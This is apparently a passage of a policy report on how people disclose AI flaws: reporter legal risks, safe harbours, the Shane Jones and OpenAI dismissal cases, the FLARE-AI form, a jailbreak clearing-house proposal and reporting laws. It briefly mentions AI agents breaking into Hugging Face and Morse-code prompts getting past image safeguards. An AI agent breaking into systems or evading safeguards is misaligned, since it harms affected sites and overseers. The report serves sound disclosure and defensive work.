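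Applying Project Zero's rule for rejected reports to AI would need more care. If a vendor decides not to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details along with its assessment of the vendor's response. Project Zero says this has made vendors assess its reports more carefully. The rule would work well for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, since a vendor that considers the behaviour harmless has little reason to object to publication. But a vendor may also reject a universal jailbreak only because its programme doesn't cover jailbreaks. In that case, the reporter should publish the rejection and keep the prompt private.

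Reporters without a well-known log can create a simpler record by publicly posting a hash of the report on the day they contact the vendor. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to reconstruct the file from it. If the reporters later release the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed on that date and hasn't changed since. The hash doesn't prove that the vendor received anything, so reporters also need to keep the sent email and any reply.

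## What does the person who reports privately risk?

Someone who reports an AI vulnerability outside a disclosure programme usually has no promise that the vendor won't sue them or close their account. An employee can also lose their job. Some people who reported privately have received public thanks, and others have faced pressure to keep quiet, but too few cases have been published to show how likely either outcome is.

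### Hacking laws and terms of use

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Someone who opens a company's exposed database may break this law, even if they only want to confirm the hole before reporting it. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges under the act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't apply in other countries. It may also not cover much research on model behaviour. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

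A student who types a jailbreak into her own chatbot account has probably violated the vendor's terms of use, even though she hasn't opened anyone else's data. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets point out that such terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" and automatic data collection. If she runs a script that tries hundreds of rewordings to see how reliably the jailbreak works, she may also break the ban on automatic data collection.

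The vendor can respond by closing her account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies and that some also worried about their chances of being hired at one. A ban is probably a more common risk than a lawsuit, because it takes the vendor almost no effort and software can impose it before anyone reads the report.

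### What a safe harbour covers

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour, the vendor's promise not to act against good-faith researchers, in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the traditional ones. That is about 54 of the 264 vendors overall, or one in five. The difference is probably because companies with more complete policies are more likely both to mention AI and to protect researchers, not because mentioning AI causes a company to protect them.

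The other legal provisions often give researchers little guidance. About a third of traditional policies require researchers to comply with the law, but three-quarters of those name no particular law, only something like "all applicable laws and regulations". Some policies also exclude people from certain countries.

A safe harbour usually protects people who follow the programme's rules. GitHub, for example, promises not to sue or call the police over "accidental or good faith violations of this policy", and grants a limited exemption from its other site rules. IBM (2025) adds requirements to its definition of good-faith research. Someone who writes to a founder instead of using the programme may not meet such conditions, and a vendor with no programme has usually made no such promise. A safe harbour may not cover a jailbreak even when the reporter uses the vendor's own safety mailbox, because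 the programme containing the safe harbour excludes jailbreaks.

Some companies offer protection only to people who accept their terms when they submit a report. HackerOne warns that this creates doubt about whether research done before the report is protected, which is when most of the testing happens. It recommends protecting good-faith research by default. It also says a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

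Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research. It covers tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to get past its safeguards. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

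HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The AI version also applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. A start-up can therefore authorise tests of its chatbot, but it can't promise that the company supplying the underlying model won't ban the tester. Because the AI version is for HackerOne's customers, it does little for people reporting to vendors with no programme, who need an informal route most.

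### What the new state laws leave out

US states have begun to regulate AI developers without adding this protection. In August, Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a leading AI model. This omission mainly affects people who use AI to find flaws in other systems, for example by asking a model to sort the results of a network scan.

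Disclose.io expects any harm to be indirect, but says that this is its own inference. Two of the bills, one in Michigan and a stalled one in Illinois, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. The four new laws are narrower and cover cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Except in Connecticut, that wording could still include an authorised test that an AI agent runs by itself. A developer with a duty to plan for cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous security question, even from someone with permission to test the system. Most of the bills concern disasters with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary test comes close to causing that much harm. But a developer may comply by restricting any capability that could in theory cause such a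 disaster. AI companies were already refusing ambiguous security questions, so the laws may not change much.

Connecticut's law counts harmful access to a system as a cyberattack only if the access is unauthorised or exceeds its authorisation. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states because it keeps authorised tests out of the category that developers must guard against. But the definition alone doesn't prohibit a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse.

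### Precautions that reporters can take

An unexpected message about a security hole looks much like the ones criminals send. Roomster's lawyer, for example, said the company had feared extortion when JayeLTee and Dissent wrote to it. HackerOne's safe harbours don't cover research done for extortion, so a reporter who withholds the details until the vendor names a price could lose that protection. The safest first message describes the flaw, or asks for the right contact, and doesn't mention payment. The reporter can ask about a bounty later.

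A publication deadline is useful, but it can sound like a threat. Mindgard and Transluce reduce this problem by publishing their timetables in advance, so a vendor can see that it isn't being singled out. An individual can do something similar by citing a published policy, such as CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure policy.

While testing, reporters should do no more than they need to prove the flaw. An Anthropic disclosure policy quoted by CyberScoop limits researchers to actions "minimally required" for that purpose and forbids them to copy data out of the system or delete it. With an open database, viewing one or two records may be enough. Paradox.ai could say that Carroll and Curry had downloaded only seven records. If they had copied millions, it would have been hard to tell them from thieves. Wiz took a bigger risk when it altered a post on Moltbook.

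The equivalent for a jailbreak is to stop once the safeguard has clearly failed, without collecting further dangerous answers. A reporter who has to keep an answer or a customer's record as evidence can redact it and delete it once the vendor has confirmed the flaw.

HackerOne says that under some privacy laws it may be unclear whether a researcher's access counts as a data breach that the company must report, and that prior authorisation can help settle the question. A company that never authorised the test has more reason to treat the reporter as an intruder. A dated log of every test helps both sides, because the company can more easily rule out a wider breach if the reporter can list exactly which records they opened and when.

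In the same policy, Anthropic asked researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw without notifying the company. Anyone who plans to involve a coordinator or warn a second vendor should therefore tell the first vendor in writing beforehand.

Reporters can also limit who learns their name, for example by asking CERT/CC to withhold it. GitHub won't give a reporter's name to another affected company without written permission. It also requires that company to promise not to sue before it shares even anonymous details from the report. A pseudonym gives some protection too, but may make a vendor less willing to believe the report.

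### Thanks and retaliation

Several of the best-documented reports to AI vendors ended well for the reporter. Paradox.ai thanked Carroll and Curry, and Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan. All three researchers were experienced and had convincing evidence, so a student reporting a first flaw can't count on the same treatment. Published cases may also leave out the worst outcomes, since someone who receives a lawyer's letter may agree to keep quiet. Piao and colleagues cite earlier work in which academics faced hostility when they reported flaws in conventional software.

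Longpre's remark about closed accounts is evidence that bans happen. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to know how many people tested the same models and kept their accounts. Vendors could publish those figures without revealing any jailbreaks.

### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

Employees face a different risk. They usually know whom to tell inside the company, but their employer can discipline them for telling anyone else. Safe harbours deal with hacking claims and site rules, not employment contracts, so they are of little use to employees.

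Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, reported a flaw in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, which Microsoft used in its own product, Copilot Designer. Jones had found a way past some of the model's safeguards while testing it independently in late 2023. The dates come from Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, and GeekWire.

| Date | Whom Jones told | What happened |
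|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Microsoft managers, then its internal security incident system | The security team closed the case that day and suggested telling OpenAI |
| 9 December | OpenAI, through its website | Jones got no reply |
| 14 December | OpenAI's board, in an open letter on LinkedIn | Microsoft's legal department demanded that Jones delete it, and he did |
| 30 January 2024 | Members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general | Jones later met Senate committee staff |
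| 6 March | Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission | The commission confirmed that it had received the letter |

Microsoft told GeekWire that it had recommended its internal channels to Jones so that it could test his concerns before he took them public. But Jones had used those channels, and the security team closed his report because the problem didn't seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts. That is a reasonable test for an ordinary security hole but not for a flaw in a model's behaviour. Microsoft also had a mailbox for concerns about responsible AI. Jones writes that messages sent there went to five employees and received no tracking number, and that a senior leader for Copilot Designer said his team didn't receive them.

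Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated Jones's technique and found that it did not bypass their safety systems. The letters don't describe the technique, so outsiders can't check this. They could more easily test his finding that the prompt "car accident" sometimes made Copilot Designer produce sexualised images of women. He told O'Brien (2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*) that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of these problems. If so, Microsoft could have reduced them without waiting for OpenAI to change the model.

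*Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that helps people in the AI industry raise concerns, reports that CNBC reproduced images like those Jones had described. Some users later found they could no longer generate such images, which suggests Microsoft changed something after the publicity. Copilot Designer stayed on the market. Jones kept working at Microsoft. OpenAI later met him and publicly thanked him for reporting that Morse code prompts could get past its image safeguards.

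Jones went to a regulator and to Congress without losing his job, although Microsoft made him withdraw his open letter and, he says, never explained why. It probably helped that he had tried the internal channels first and could give the dates.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the models did. Korbak's work with METR therefore concerned a serious failure of model behaviour, but it was not a back channel in the usual sense because OpenAI had requested the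 investigation.

The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he is quoted as saying in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

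The three cases may also have different causes. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported opening a sensitive message by accident. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

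Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. METR lists Greenblatt as a contributor to its investigation. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Disappearing messages make a leak less likely, but they also erase the record an employee could use to prove such a claim.

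On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared and why it justified firing them. They also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. Employees who get such an answer have good reason to want an outside opinion, but they need to know what they may share. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and ask it to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. Without such rules, an employee in Korbak's position would be safer with written permission that names the outside contact, the material and the messaging app.

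## Can shared reporting systems or the law replace private contacts?

Shared reporting systems can help a researcher work out whom to tell about a flaw, but they can't yet deliver one report to every affected company or make a vendor fix anything. The main laws in Europe and California mostly require companies to tell governments about attacks and accidents that have already happened. They do much less to help an outsider who wants to warn a company about a jailbreak before anyone uses it.

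### What FLARE-AI's designers found

FLARE-AI is an open-source website for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers at several universities and companies built it partly because people kept asking them where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. People reporting such flaws often had to fill in several forms, each requiring different information.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 of the best-known reporting forms. Two belong to OpenAI, one to Anthropic and one to Google. Three belong to CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and MITRE, a non-profit that helps run the CVE system. The other five belong to databases of AI flaws and incidents, and to 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty programme that buys reports about many vendors' models. The researchers found five common problems and designed FLARE-AI to address them.

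| Problem | What the comparison found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Forms are hard to find and understand | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports | Lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Scope is unclear | Forms accept different flaws and classify them differently | Accepts any flaw or incident |
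| Important details are missing | Forms have between 7 and 53 fields, yet most ask only for the model's name | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
| Recipients rarely share reports | There is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors | Prepares one report for several recipients |
| Evidence may be illegal | Few forms warn people about images of child sexual abuse, which can be illegal even to possess | Directs the reporter to the authorities and doesn't take the material |

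The missing details matter because a name like "Claude" covers many models, which people can use on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need to know which version the reporter used, how they accessed it and where they were, since local laws differ. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they treat it, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

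Eight of the 12 systems have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. This is compatible with the finding that developers rarely share reports, because a company can have a policy that allows sharing and seldom use it. The comparison covers only organisations that have a form, so it leaves out vendors with no channel, whose flaws are the hardest to report.

Between June and August 2025, FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Academics were the largest group, with 14, and nine experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, FLARE-AI has a few compulsory questions, followed by optional ones that appear only when relevant.

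Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the designers corrected these. The trials helped show whether people could complete the form, but not whether vendors fix flaws faster when they receive a completed form, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

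### How one report reaches several recipients

The student who found a paragraph that makes a chatbot answer almost anything could report it through FLARE-AI. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She would answer no, yes and no, so the form would later include questions about malicious use but skip those about past harm.

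She then names the model and describes the flaw. The form shows her the vendor's relevant policies and suggests which organisations should receive the report. It produces a file in a standard format (JSON-LD) that a company's software can sort automatically. She can download this file without giving her name, and the site doesn't keep a copy. She can also ask the site to send it for her.

The research paper on FLARE-AI describes a choice of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. But *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) calls the version released on 1 July 2026 a demo that delivers reports to only "a few organizations" that have agreed to receive them, and doesn't give their number. For all other organisations, selecting a name only adds it to a list, and the reporter has to send the file herself, so a student who ticks a company's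 name and closes the page may wrongly believe she has warned it.

Even so, the demo saves work. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more. With FLARE-AI, the student can write the report once and attach it to a dozen emails. But she still needs an address for each company and someone there who will read the report.

### From FLARE-AI to CERT/CC

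One route FLARE-AI connects to is VINCE, the online platform where CERT/CC takes in reports and discusses them with vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review the report with the AI Security Incident Response Team, which is part of the same institute. If they think it is warranted, they contact the affected developers, the vendors, and the companies that have built the faulty part into their own products. They can then assign a CVE identifier and publish a note for users.

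Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute who leads the AI team and advised FLARE-AI, says a reporter may spot a problem in one system but isn't "looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness. A coordinator can do that, which is its main advantage over a friend at one lab. If a prompt injection works because of a software component that 20 coding assistants share, the friend can get one assistant fixed, while CERT/CC can look for the other 19.

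The process suits security holes better than jailbreaks. After a vendor changes the model behind a hosted chatbot, an outside expert may be unable to reproduce the flaw. Longpre and colleagues add that a model often has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. CERT/CC's analysts can see that a program ran an attacker's command, but they often have to use judgement to decide whether a chatbot's answer broke a safeguard.

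### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation, which they call a clearinghouse, that would handle jailbreaks from the first report to publication. It would have four jobs:

- **Intake.** It would accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking their identity and having them sign a limited NDA.
- **Grading.** It would judge severity by one standard for all companies and ask outside specialists to check the most serious answers.
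- **Embargo.** It would notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the labs a limited period to fix the flaw.
- **Credit and statistics.** After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that the labs provide, and report how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

FLARE-AI does only part of the first job and part of the third. It passes on a report but doesn't decide how serious the flaw is, negotiate a deadline or chase a company that hasn't replied. It also lets people create a report anonymously, whereas the clearing house would check their identity. That check would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers and receive details of other people's findings, but it would also discourage people who fear that a vendor will close their account.

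The proposal would solve several problems that personal contacts can't. A student's report would get the same grade as one from a well-connected tester, and a lab that considered a jailbreak harmless would have to disagree with an independent expert instead of an unknown researcher. The statistics would show which companies are slow without revealing how any jailbreak works.

### What could go wrong with a clearing house

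A central collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues raise this danger and avoid much of it by not storing reports. A clearing house couldn't avoid it so easily, because it would need the prompts to test them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host data that labs could use to train their filters.

Collections of working jailbreaks already exist. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests new models against ones that worked before. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the reports from their bounties, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange collections of jailbreaks. A clearing house would add another, more attractive target, since a single break-in could expose unfixed flaws in every major lab's models. It could limit the damage by keeping full prompts offline, encrypting them for named analysts, and deleting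 them once all the affected vendors had a fix. The last step is difficult for open-weight models because some people will keep running them without the fix.

The second problem is that vendors may refuse to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that FLARE-AI depends on labs choosing to engage, as does their own proposal. CERT/CC has some power over unwilling software vendors because it normally publishes a flaw after 45 days. A clearing house couldn't credibly threaten to publish a jailbreak for biological weapons, though it could still name the model and give its own severity grade.

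The fund could also lose some independence if the labs pay the bounties, because a lab that dislikes its grades could threaten to leave. This risk would be smaller if each lab's contribution were fixed for several years, or if a government paid for the grading.

Coordinators can also be slow. In one of the website experiments, a national response team sent warnings only on Mondays. A direct message is better for an exposed database such as DeepSeek's, because a coordinator would add a step between the finder and the engineer who can close it. The delay matters less for a universal jailbreak that affects five labs, since the finder would otherwise have to locate the right team at each lab.

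A system that makes reporting easy can also overwhelm the people who read the reports. Long forms discourage people with nothing useful to say as well as good reporters. If FLARE-AI starts delivering to every company, someone could send a worthless report to a dozen of them with one click. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, its policy is to have a human review each report and to pace submissions to "what maintainers can actually absorb". A clearing house could do the same for AI vendors, rejecting a bad report once before a dozen companies had to read it. But it would then receive all the reports itself and need enough staff to handle them.

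Smaller vendors could be at a disadvantage too. Longpre and colleagues warn that large companies can more easily connect their systems to machine-readable reports. A start-up with two engineers would probably find an ordinary email from someone who has already checked the flaw more useful.

### How the Fable 5 jailbreak reached the government

A report of the Fable 5 jailbreak reached the US government through personal contacts in 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

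The government then acted faster than any coordinator would have. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter imposing export controls arrived after 5 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

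The two sides disagree about what the government asked for. The source at Anthropic told Axios that the call gave no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The accounts may partly describe different conversations. Anthropic argued that day that other models could do the same thing, so at some point it knew which jailbreak the government meant.

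A clearing house might have helped by sending Anthropic and the government the same dated report with an independent severity grade. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. If a grader trusted by both sides had said so on Thursday, officials would have had a reason to wait. But the grader would have had only a day, and the dispute wasn't purely technical. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration over military use of its models, and Herrera and Nolan report that officials were also unhappy about which foreign companies had access to Mythos.

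### The route Anthropic opened afterwards

Anthropic responded by setting up a formal way to report one kind of jailbreak, those that get a model to help with cyberattacks. The programme is on HackerOne, is unpaid and requires no NDA. A researcher who finds such a jailbreak in Fable 5 no longer needs to know someone at the company to report it.

In its announcement that Fable 5 would return, Anthropic also promised to create a team that would monitor the main reporting channels day and night. If the team confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to cripple a power grid, it would immediately start deploying temporary protections. Anthropic said it would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let officials test the new safeguards. Prompt notice would make officials less likely to first hear of a serious jailbreak from one of Anthropic's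 rivals.

Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days, which it says lets it research jailbreaks. When a researcher reports a technique, the company can search recent conversations for signs that someone else has already used it. Keeping the data also means customers lose some privacy.

The programme treats only some unwanted answers as jailbreaks worth fixing. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 are meant to block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and work that has professional uses but is dangerous when misused, such as developing exploits. They also block many fairly harmless requests as a safety margin, and a jailbreak that works only on those requests is a minor flaw. Anthropic doesn't consider a trick that reveals the model's standing instructions a cyber risk, because it publishes those instructions.

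Anthropic plans to use its draft severity scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks. A jailbreak's grade can change greatly over time. In the examples Anthropic published with the draft, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

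AI models improve quickly, so a jailbreak may score lower just because the vendor took two months to review it. A fair system would grade the jailbreak as of the day the report arrived and record any later change separately.

The draft also helps reporters by letting reviewers raise the grade if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix. OpenAI has cited the difficulty of fixing model flaws as a reason to exclude them from bounties, but on this scale it is a reason to take them more seriously.

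The public has little evidence of what the programme has achieved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, reported on 1 September that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This statement covers only the top level of the scale and doesn't include how many less serious jailbreaks people reported or how long Anthropic took to fix them.

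Participants in a bounty before Fable 5's launch made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, which worked for particular tasks, according to SC Media. Amazon's researchers found another narrow one within days of the launch. There are many more narrow jailbreaks than universal ones, so this isn't surprising, but it shows why a company needs a way to hear from outsiders after its own testing ends.

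### What the law requires

Laws could, in principle, force vendors to accept reports, which no voluntary system can do. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its duties take effect in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required a manufacturer to tell the authorities when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. For severe security incidents, the same first two deadlines apply, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

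The duty to accept reports from outsiders starts later, on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact address for people who find flaws. They must report any vulnerability they find in another company's component to that company. Once an update is available, they must also publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes, though they may sometimes delay this. The duty to publish would make unannounced repairs like the one to Claude Code's sandbox harder to justify.

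The Act applies to AI products that people install, such as Cursor's editor, and to the remote services those products need to work. It generally doesn't apply to services that exist only as websites. It also concerns cybersecurity, so it fits an open database or a prompt injection that steals files much better than a jailbreak that produces instructions for making a weapon.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with models. Developers of the most capable models can sign its safety chapter to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious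 harm. The code mentions reporting channels and bug bounties as possible ways to monitor a model after release, but doesn't require either. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which only very large models reach. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers, for example, loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters, if someone is injured as a result. The law also requires the office to set up a way for the public to report such incidents, which gives outsiders a formal route that doesn't go through the company.

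| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | Attackers exploiting a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

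SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside testers such as METR, so an employee still needs the company's permission to share information with them.

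Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government has also begun to build a clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has said it will take part. It may help agencies share information about software flaws, but it is not the independent body for all kinds of jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

### What remains for private routes

All three sets of rules require a report only after something has gone badly wrong. Mindgard's report about Cursor described a demonstration rather than an attack, so it wouldn't have triggered the 24-hour deadline even if the Act had applied at the time. A universal jailbreak that a researcher has tested at home and shown to nobody isn't a serious incident under the EU code or a critical safety incident in California. The student who has one can't use these rules to make the vendor answer her.

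The rules also do not require a lab to warn its competitors when it learns that a jailbreak works on their models too. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report faulty components may eventually help when a start-up's product contains another company's model, because the start-up would have to report the fault to that company. The duty does not cover rival labs, because they do not supply each other's components.

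FLARE-AI doesn't fill this gap either, because it doesn't prepare reports in the form that a regulator requires. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not compliance. Some of the organisations it connects to can forward a report to the authorities.

The European law could make the biggest difference for ordinary security holes. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 AI vendors, and those that sell installable software in the EU will have to publish a contact by December 2027. Researchers will then be less likely to have to guess an address, though vendors may still delay the fix. Many of the 96 sell data science platforms, and the law may not cover vendors that offer them only as a website.
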